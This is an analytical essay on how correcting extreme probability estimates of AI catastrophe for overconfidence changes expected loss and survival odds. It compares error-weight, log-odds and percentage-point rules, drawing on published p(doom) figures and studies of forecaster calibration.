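# How humility about extreme AI risk estimates changes expected value at the high end and the low end

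## Extreme estimates of AI catastrophe and the losses they imply

People who study or build advanced AI often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster for humanity, known as p(doom). Published estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Suppose one person puts the probability at 99% and another at 0.01%. A critic can tell both that nobody knows enough about an unprecedented technology to be so sure. If both accept the criticism, the first might move to 90% and the second to 1%. The first person's expected loss would then fall by about a tenth, while the second's would grow a hundredfold. One can therefore argue that humility about AI risk, if asked of everyone alike, favours spending more on AI safety.

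A person's *catastrophe estimate*, p, is the probability that person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster within a stated period. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They call it existential when humanity could never recover its full potential, for example because everyone is dead or because AI systems have permanently taken power from people. Despite its name, the catastrophe estimate covers only existential risks in their sense.

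*Expected loss* is the estimated probability of catastrophe, p, multiplied by the value that would be lost, V. V may include only the eight billion people now alive, or also the generations who would have followed them. Using the same V for both people isolates the effect of changing p.

A *humility correction* is a change someone makes to an extreme estimate because they may be overconfident, not because they have new evidence about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has made something close to one, though from a less extreme starting point. In 2024 he said he personally thought the risk was "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page of quotations from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. His all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the views of people who disagree with him, is 10–20%. Moving from the first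 figure to the second cuts his expected loss by at least 60%, without any new evidence about AI.

Such corrections can go wrong. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer scaled an alarming first result down to 3.38% to allow for various biases. A year later, the writer decided that this method was completely wrong and had cut the estimated risk more than tenfold. The new figure of 17.42% reflects both the reversal of that correction and changes to some of the writer's underlying judgements about AI.

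### What the published estimates cover

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, is the usual example of near-certainty about AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his figure as 99.99%. Business Insider gives 99.9% within the next hundred years, and the host of an Info-Tech Research Group interview puts him at over 99% for the same period. Business Insider drew on Yampolskiy's 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but in the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the phrase "99.99 and many more nines percent" comes from Fridman's introduction. When Fridman asks him directly for the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) destroys civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy replies with a comparison instead of a number. He says the question amounts to asking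 whether people can write the most complex software ever with no bugs at the first attempt and keep it free of bugs for a century.

His view is also conditional on people creating general superintelligence. If they do, he sees no good long-term outcome, and he says the only way to win is not to play. The outcomes he fears include some in which people survive without control, "like animals in a zoo". This condition matters a good deal for p. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would be fatal, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century, has a catastrophe estimate of about 50% for the century, if AI poses no other permanent danger.

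The person usually cited at the low end is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta. Public lists put his estimate below 0.01%, citing his remark that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The remark contains no percentage, and taken literally it would put his estimate far lower. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives about a one in a million chance of extinction by asteroid or comet over the next century, a hundredth of 0.01%.

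LeCun's statements in 2026 are no more exact. Axios quotes him as calling p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and saying that any guess would be a wild one. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and wrong. Earlier, a commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a LessWrong forum post, asked whether LeCun was on record claiming even that the risk is below 0.1%. The 0.01% figure is best read as a stand-in for firm dismissal. Grady Booch, a software engineer, came closer to giving an estimate in 2023, when he compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner.

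Most published figures lie well inside these extremes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning. Older estimates come from larger groups. The research project AI Impacts surveyed about 2,700 AI researchers in 2023. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting political events, tried to persuade one another. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the results. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a low estimate and shows how he reached it. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes him at length to dispute him.

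| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Human extinction | 100 years | Business Insider |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | Axios |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Business Insider |
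| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI | Into the very distant future | *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Medians 3% and 0.38% | Human extinction | By 2100 | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |

These estimates cover different outcomes and time periods, so they can't be compared directly. Hubinger's is a stronger claim than it looks beside Hinton's because he counts only extinction within the next ten years. Anyone who accepts it must give at least as high a probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Amodei's figure may cover events from which humanity could recover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes him giving a 10–25% chance of something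 going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not be permanent either. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that many people give no time horizon.

The wording of the question and the choice of average also affect the 2023 survey's results. The mean answer was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Scher and colleagues report that, on a different question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Critics have faulted the survey for non-response bias, since the researchers who answered may differ from those who did not. The survey and the tournament both predate the AI systems behind the warnings of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the same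 groups would say now.

Months of argument in the tournament did not produce agreement. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a nearly fiftyfold spread, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or less. The essay that reports these results describes all such figures as guesses because there are no comparable past events and no trustworthy model to derive them from. Hinton likewise told CNN that people who state these probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

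The charge of overconfidence may apply in both directions, as in the dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. He arrives at 2.6% by multiplying the chances that people build superintelligent agents (90%), that ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%), that better methods also fail (30%), that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%) and that the AI is able to defeat humanity (80%). He thinks writers who are nearly certain of doom are overconfident. His critic replies that being more than 97% sure that misaligned AI will not destroy or disempower humanity is also an extreme position, and that he should reflect on whether his optimism is warranted.

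### The corrections by ratio, difference and survival

Suppose both people in the opening example accept the charge. Correcting an estimate from p to q changes the expected loss from pV to qV. We can compare the two losses by their ratio or their difference, or we can look instead at the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − p. We can call this chance "survival" for convenience, although catastrophe also includes permanent disasters that leave people alive.

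| | From 99% to 90% | From 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.99V to 0.90V | 0.0001V to 0.01V |
| Ratio | Falls by 9% | Rises a hundredfold |
| Difference | 0.09V less | 0.0099V more |
| Chance of survival | 1% to 10%, a tenfold rise | 99.99% to 99%, a fall of 1% |

Dividing the new expected loss by the old one gives q/p. V cancels out, so the hundredfold rise is the same whether V stands for eight billion lives or for the whole human future. The rise is large because a small p has a lot of room to increase. Moving from 0.01% to 50% would multiply the expected loss by 5,000, while moving from 99% to 50% would roughly halve it. Imprecise reporting of the famous estimates also matters much more at the low end. Yampolskiy's figure could be 99%, 99.9% or 99.99% without changing the expected loss by more than 1%, but the expected loss differs by a factor of a hundred depending on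 whether LeCun's dismissal means 0.01% or one in a million.

When the two corrections are measured by subtraction, their order by size reverses, and the one at the high end is larger. If V is the eight billion people now alive and the catastrophe is extinction, the person at 99% expects 7.92 billion deaths before the correction and 7.2 billion after it, a decrease of 720 million. The person at 0.01% expects 800,000 deaths before and 80 million after, an increase of about 79 million. The change at the high end is about nine times as large. A government that averaged the two people's estimates with equal weight would therefore see its expected loss fall from about 0.495V to 0.455V after both corrections.

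The two results are consistent because a hundredfold increase in a very small quantity can be smaller in absolute terms than a 9% reduction in a very large one. For example, a village that grows a hundredfold can gain fewer people than a large city loses when its population falls by a tenth.

The chance of survival matters for anything that has value only if humanity is still there to use it, such as long-term savings. Suppose a pension pot will be worth $100,000 at retirement if no catastrophe comes first and nothing if one does, ignoring all other risks. Its expected value is $100,000 multiplied by 1 − p. For the person at 99%, the humility correction raises this from $1,000 to $10,000. For the person at 0.01%, the correction lowers it from $99,990 to $99,000, which would hardly change anyone's retirement plans.

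The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports the AI researcher François Chollet as arguing that people would still need a pension even if AI became more general. Advice to be less sure is of little use to a reader who already leans toward his view, but someone nearly certain of doom, who may have stopped saving altogether, has much more reason to reconsider.

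Whether a correction to an extreme estimate has a larger proportional effect at the low end or the high end depends on which outcome one measures. The expected loss changes most, proportionally, when catastrophe seems nearly impossible, while the expected value of a pension, or of a forest planted for the next century, changes most when survival seems nearly impossible. Correcting a risk estimate from 99.99%, the figure that Axios gives for Yampolskiy, to 99% mirrors a correction from 0.01% to 1%. It multiplies the chance of survival by a hundred and lowers the expected loss by about 1%.

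The opening example is not symmetrical in this way. Its pessimist gives survival a 1 in 100 chance, while its optimist gives catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance, so part of the contrast between a tenfold and a hundredfold change comes from the choice of numbers. Judging whether the two people have been equally humble requires a rule for comparing corrections.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine which of these measures should guide a decision. The fact that the old figure was a hundred times too small matters to someone who based a budget on the expected loss. But spending on AI safety works by reducing p, so its value depends on how much it reduces p.

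## What makes two humility corrections equal

People can be overconfident because their argument contains a flaw they missed, or because they habitually read too much into the evidence. Two people are equally humble if they make the same allowance for the same kind of mistake, so any rule for comparing their corrections depends on which kind of mistake they are likely to have made.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

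Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt this figure. The report's authors may have made a mistake, and their figure applies only if they haven't. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

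P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability if it is unsound. The report gives only P(X|A), so readers have to estimate P(X|¬A) and the probability that the argument is sound themselves. In the terms of Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the report's figure is a confidence level inside the argument, and the reader's overall estimate is one outside it.

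In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks very solid. They give the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, and the possibility that the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion. The reader's estimate should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to have been flawed than sound.

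Ord and colleagues suspect that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for most arguments. They cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a flaw. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to reach a risk of less than two in a billion per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole analysis about a 0.3% chance of error, more than a million times the calculated risk.

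Developers who want to show that an AI system is safe to deploy have the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a structured argument that a system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven independent components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each.

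Ord and colleagues' main test case was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which critics feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They counted this as at least 6.5 billion deaths, leaving out future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 0.15 in a million. If the safety argument also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered a generous assumption, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had much idea what that probability was, and that such a low figure would need its own argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

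They also praised the physicists for resting their case on three arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that even stable ones could not lose their electric charge, which a disaster would require. The third was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A second argument helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

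The earlier safety arguments were each challenged within two years. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might produce them under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate, but a year later a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned the work that appeared in 2008.

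This history is good evidence that safety arguments in the field can fail. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of disaster when an argument fails, because each time physicists reached the same reassuring conclusion with a different argument. Johnson suspects they were looking for that conclusion and quotes a CERN theorist who called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", but he doesn't infer that the collider is dangerous.

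Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it. When the original estimate is one in a billion, however, almost any replacement is higher. They add that doubt likewise lowers extremely high estimates, and that the asymmetry comes only from their focus on very low ones. Their formula therefore applies both to someone who is 99% sure of AI catastrophe and to someone who puts the probability at 0.01%.

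### How far the formula moves each estimate

The *error weight*, ε, is the probability that the reasoning behind an estimate is unsound. The *fallback probability*, q, is the probability of catastrophe one would hold if it were. An original estimate p then becomes p′ = (1 − ε)p + εq. Dividing both sides by p gives the multiplier, the factor by which the expected loss changes:

p′/p = (1 − ε) + εq/p

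The last term can't be negative, so the multiplier never falls below 1 − ε. Someone with a 10% error weight keeps at least 90% of their original expected loss, however low their fallback estimate is. The multiplier has no upper limit, because if ε and q stay fixed above zero, the last term grows without limit as p approaches zero. With an error weight of 10% and a fallback of 10%, the results are as follows.

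| Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.1% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 10.9 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1.00% | 10,001 |

Everyone moves a tenth of the way from their own estimate to the fallback, so the person already at the fallback of 10% doesn't move. The two lowest estimates start a hundredfold apart but both end at about 1%, because p hardly affects the result once it is much smaller than εq. After this correction, it matters little whether Yann LeCun's dismissal of AI doom means 0.01% or one in a million.

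But the corrected figure then depends almost entirely on ε and q, and an optimist may dispute either. Suppose he accepts the 10% chance that his reasons for optimism are wrong, but thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe would be only 0.1% even then. The correction raises his estimate from 0.01% to 0.019%, which is less than double. If he put that chance below 0.01%, the correction would lower his estimate.

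Errors that are equally likely in either direction don't cancel out when the probability is small. Taleb's *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) illustrates this with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1.5, where a result more than 6 units above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the lower value can reduce that probability by at most 1 in 32,000, while the higher value raises it to about 1 in 2,300. The average of the two probabilities is about seven times the original. The same uncertainty raises the probability of a result more than 3 units above the mean by only about a fifth.

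Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, apply the idea to an estimated probability of exactly zero. They argue that if the estimate has a 1% error rate, the probability must be at least 1%. This is too strong if the error rate is an error weight, meaning the chance that the estimate is wrong. The corrected probability is then 1% of the fallback, which is the event's probability if the estimate is wrong. It equals 1% only if the event is certain to happen in that case.

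The formula also describes a real correction. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* starts with an estimate of 42.22%, reached by reasoning about AI directly. It then gives 60% weight to superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% and 40% to the first figure. The result, 17.42%, is what the formula gives for an error weight of 60% and a fallback of 0.88%. The superforecasters' figure was for any AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the two estimates don't quite describe the same event.

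The argument for making such corrections could itself be flawed, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They consider a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The overall estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. If the two people in the opening example had the same doubts about their own corrections, the optimist would end at 0.11% instead of 1%, which is still eleven times the original estimate, and the pessimist would end at 98.1%.

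### Allowing for exaggerated evidence

People can also overestimate the strength of each piece of evidence somewhat. The effect of this error is easier to see with odds than with probabilities. The *odds* of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), so 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and 0.01% means odds of 1 to 9,999. New evidence multiplies the odds. For example, an observation that is eleven times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies the odds by eleven, whatever they were before.

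*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn this multiplication into addition. They are zero at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −9.2 at 0.01%. On this scale, the optimist in the opening example starts twice as far from 50% as the pessimist, and his correction is nearly twice as large, at 4.6 units compared with 2.4.

Suppose each person has made one mistake of the same size, such as relying on a worthless observation. Equal corrections then move both people's log-odds the same distance towards zero. Going from 99% to 90% divides the odds by 11. Multiplying the optimist's odds by 11 takes him only from 0.01% to 0.11%, so his move to 1% was far larger than this standard requires. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) offers some support for measuring evidence on this scale, since it interprets averaging several forecasters' log-odds as averaging their evidence.

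Suppose instead that both people exaggerate all their evidence by the same factor. Whoever claims more evidence should then make the larger correction. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probabilities, finds that dividing log-odds by k is the exact correction when sources exaggerate them by a factor of k. For people who exaggerate twofold, this means halving the log-odds, or taking the square root of the odds. This gives 90.9% for the pessimist and 0.99% for the optimist, almost exactly the figures in the opening example, so by this standard the two people in it have been equally humble.

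*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the corrected probability as pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where p is the original probability and a is the number that multiplies the log-odds. Setting a to 0.5 halves the log-odds. Forecasters who average several people's estimates sometimes set a above 1 instead, which makes the average more extreme and has improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

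Halving also treats 50% as the neutral point. *Dissecting Bayes* uses a more general model, in which estimates can shrink towards any chosen probability. If the neutral point were 10%, halving the log-odds distance to it would take the pessimist from 99% to 77% and the optimist from 0.01% to 0.33%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely without specific evidence for it has a reason to prefer the lower neutral point.

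Holding estimates that are too extreme is different from overestimating disaster in general. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separates the two errors in an experiment in which people judged whether cells were blasts, which are immature blood cells. One group's judgements became less extreme during the experiment, but their log-odds still had to be nearly halved (multiplied by about 0.55) to match the true frequencies. General overestimation calls for lowering every estimate. For example, dividing the odds by 11 would take 99% to 90% and 0.01% to 0.0009%. That would correct a general bias towards predicting doom, but the optimist's critics do not claim he has that bias.

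### Four rules compared

People often hedge in percentage points. For example, a sample forecast in *AIA Forecaster* about a 50-metre freestyle record goes from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. A fourth rule treats two humility corrections as equal when they move the estimates by the same number of percentage points, so lowering 99% to 90% is equal to raising 0.01% to 9.01%.

| Rule | 99% becomes | 0.01% becomes | Expected loss at the high end | Expected loss at the low end |
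|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error weight, 10% fallback | 90.1% | 1.01% | Falls by 9% | Rises 101-fold |
| Halve the log-odds | 90.9% | 0.99% | Falls by 8% | Rises 99-fold |
| Same log-odds shift towards 50% | 90% | 0.11% | Falls by 9% | Rises 11-fold |
| Nine percentage points towards 50% | 90% | 9.01% | Falls by 9% | Rises 901-fold |

All four rules leave the pessimist at about 90% and change the optimist's expected loss by a far larger proportion. The asymmetry therefore has the same direction under every rule, but its size ranges from elevenfold to about nine-hundredfold. Anyone who relies on the hundredfold figure in the opening example needs to defend the first or second rule. In absolute terms, the first three rules lower the pessimist's expected loss by more than they raise the optimist's, while under the nine-point rule both change by 0.09V.

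One could remove the asymmetry by requiring equal proportional changes in the catastrophe estimate. Going from 99% to 90% divides the estimate by 1.1, so the optimist's estimate would rise only from 0.01% to 0.011%. But proportional changes depend on which outcome one measures, as with the pension. If the pessimist instead multiplied his 1% chance of survival by 1.1, his catastrophe estimate would fall only to 98.9%. The four rules in the table avoid this problem, as long as a 10% fallback for catastrophe becomes a 90% fallback for survival.

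The nine-point rule is the hardest of the four to defend as equal humility. It divides the pessimist's odds by 11 but multiplies the optimist's by about 990, and no obvious kind of mistake would justify both changes. The error-weight rule has the firmest basis, because it follows from the laws of probability once someone accepts values for ε and q. The two log-odds rules are reasonable if the problem is that people exaggerate their evidence, and the choice between them depends on whether the exaggeration grows with the amount of evidence a person claims.

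The choice of scale also matters when people adopt part of someone else's view. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* acknowledges that a logarithmic adjustment would have been as defensible as the linear one. Applying the same 40% and 60% weights to log-odds would have given 4.9%, less than a third of the published figure. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging log-odds, unlike averaging probabilities, takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities.

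Forecasters have to make a similar choice when they score predictions. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about how different probabilities compare. Suppose the corrected figures in the opening example, 90% and 1%, are right. A quadratic rule penalises the square of the error in probability, so the penalty for the pessimist's original 99% is about 80 times the penalty for the optimist's original 0.01%. A logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, reduces the ratio to about four. Under both rules, the pessimist made the worse forecasting error, even though the optimist's expected loss was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

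Even if both people accept the error-weight rule, the contrast between them depends on how they divide their doubt between the error weight ε and the fallback q. The optimist's result depends almost entirely on the product of the two. An error weight of 2% with a fallback of 50% has the same product as 10% with 10%, so he again moves from 0.01% to about 1%, a hundredfold increase, while the pessimist moves only from 99% to 98%. An error weight of 20% with a fallback of 5% also takes the optimist to about 1%, but it takes the pessimist to 80%.

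A 50% fallback is a strong assumption because it means catastrophe and survival are equally likely if the original reasoning fails. Someone who sees many possible outcomes, most of them survivable, would choose a lower fallback and need a larger error weight to reach the same result. With a fallback of 2%, the optimist would have to think his reasoning had about a 50% chance of being unsound before his estimate reached 1%.

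## How large a correction the evidence supports at each end

A 50% error weight would be a harsh judgement on the optimist's reasoning, and 10% would be a mild one. Studies of how often confident experts' forecasts have been wrong give some idea of which is more realistic.

### Experts who felt sure

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. The project ran for almost 20 years. *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary, explains that experts typically rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, reports that 15% of the events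 experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called a sure thing did not.

The experts seem to have been worse when they were sure something would happen, but a similar error weight can explain both results. One of the three outcomes had to occur, so one picked at random would happen a third of the time. Suppose an expert's reasoning is either sound, so that "impossible" events never happen and sure things always do, or unsound, so that the ratings are no better than random. Since "impossible" events happened 15% of the time, and 15% is 45% of a third, the error weight is 45%. Sure things would fail two-thirds of the time if the reasoning was unsound, so a failure rate of just over 25% implies an error weight of about 38%. On these assumptions, the experts were about equally overconfident at both ends.

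The ratings are weak evidence about someone whose estimate is 0.01%. An expert who put an event at 2% had to rate it either 0 or 1, where 1 stood for 10%. Experts therefore rated some events zero that they thought were only unlikely, and 45% is probably a little too high. The study also doesn't justify ignoring experts. Tetlock calls that conclusion "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

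A smaller part of the project covered much longer periods. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last outcomes became known in 2022.

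| Forecasters | Events given less than 50% that happened | Events given more than 50% that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists, on nuclear weapons | 18 of 792 (2%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 65 of 1,711 (4%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Border specialists, on borders | 96 of 1,066 (9%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Others, on borders | 214 of 2,238 (10%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

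These are not error rates for extreme claims. Someone who gives events a 70% chance should be wrong 30% of the time, which is about the overall rate in the right-hand column. The contrast between the columns also reflects how rare change was. Over 25 years, only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change, so someone who always predicted no change would usually have been right without knowing much.

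On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, although the underestimate was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. Raising every low estimate would have made the average nuclear forecast less accurate.

Tetlock and colleagues also note that people often make long-range estimates too low because they don't account for how risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than their five-year estimate implied.

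An optimist about AI could make this mistake too. If he arrived at 0.01% by thinking about a typical year, his estimate for the century should be about 1%. He would then need to make the whole hundredfold correction in the opening example, even if his reasoning about AI was perfect. But this doesn't help justify the correction for someone who had the century in mind from the start.

### Answers in percentages and answers as "1 in X"

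The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament of AI experts and superforecasters, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming US president. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first survey.

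The institute changed two things at once, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may lead people to give very small numbers. Percentages may lead them to give larger ones, since people rarely use figures below 1% in everyday life. It isn't obvious that either answer reflects what the respondents believed.

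AI experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably influenced tournament participants less than the public. Even a much weaker effect would matter, though. If the change of format divided the AI experts' median by 600, a thousandth of its effect on the public, their estimate would fall from 3% to 0.005%, half the optimist's original figure.

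The experiment weakens the case for raising every low answer, because a very low number may not reflect great confidence. Applying a 10% error weight and a 10% fallback to the public's two median answers about AI raises the 2% answer to 2.8%, which increases the expected loss by 40%. The same correction raises the answer of 1 in 30 million to about 1%, which multiplies the expected loss by 300,000. Yet there is no reason to think that respondents became hundreds of thousands of times more confident between the two surveys. Most of the second increase would undo the effect of the new format and examples.

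The correction brings the two answers close together only because the same 10% fallback dominates the lower one, and people have to estimate the fallback too. An optimist who thinks in percentages might choose 1% or 10%. If he thought in terms of "1 in X", he might choose 1 in 10,000, and the correction would then leave his estimate of 0.01% unchanged.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Halving the log-odds can't correct an estimate of zero, because its log-odds are minus infinity. The error-weight rule raises it to εq, whether the forecaster was certain or had only rounded down.

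### One-in-a-million confidence

In 2015, the Global Priorities Project published an online calculator for working out how much to worry about AI. Users had to choose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a list that ran from 90% to 0.01%. Some people complained they couldn't choose one in a million. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had earlier distinguished the confidence an argument supports if it is sound from the confidence that remains after allowing for mistakes in the argument, replied that hardly anyone could justify so much confidence about the future of technology.

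Part of his case came from psychology experiments with true-or-false trivia questions. By his account, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. If people whose reasoning fails are still right half the time by luck, these rates imply error weights of about 39% and 10%. The 39% is close to the figures from Tetlock's study.

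Alexander also pointed out that someone who is right to give a one in a million chance of error should be able to make a million similar predictions and get only about one wrong. At 25 predictions a page, the list would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Even leading figures in a field have been wrong much sooner than that. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

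His other argument was that a tiny estimate commits people to claims they may never have considered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers build an AI as capable as a rat this century, and a 10% chance that, if they do, they can reach human level mostly by making it bigger. The chance of human-level AI is then at least 1%. Anyone who puts it at one in a million must think that at least one of these steps is far less likely.

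This is a good argument against near-certainty that human-level AI won't arrive. It is weaker against someone who expects human-level AI but thinks people will keep control of it. Persuading that person also requires estimating the probabilities of the later steps to catastrophe, as Bentham's Bulldog does in reaching an estimate of 2.6%.

One reply is that people often make correct one-in-a-million claims. Alexander accepted this for lotteries, where anyone who knows the number of tickets can calculate the chance of winning. Official statistics can also yield tiny probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the annual risk of death in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. They contrast these risks with unique events, such as a war with North Korea, for which there may be no comparable cases to count.

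*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, takes the reply further by rejecting the common view that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% chance if smaller disasters have happened before. The chance of getting 20 heads in a row is less than one in a million, and for 40 it is less than one in a trillion. The essay argues that many large systems, including complex ones, similarly push probabilities close to zero or one. It adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

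The coin example works only if the coin is fair. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the coin has two heads, the chance of getting 40 heads is also about one in a thousand, roughly a billion times the original figure, so the example shows why the error weight matters. The historical pattern can't support one-in-a-million confidence either. Even if 50 technological revolutions in a row had slowed down, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a first exception, would give about a 2% chance that the next one wouldn't.

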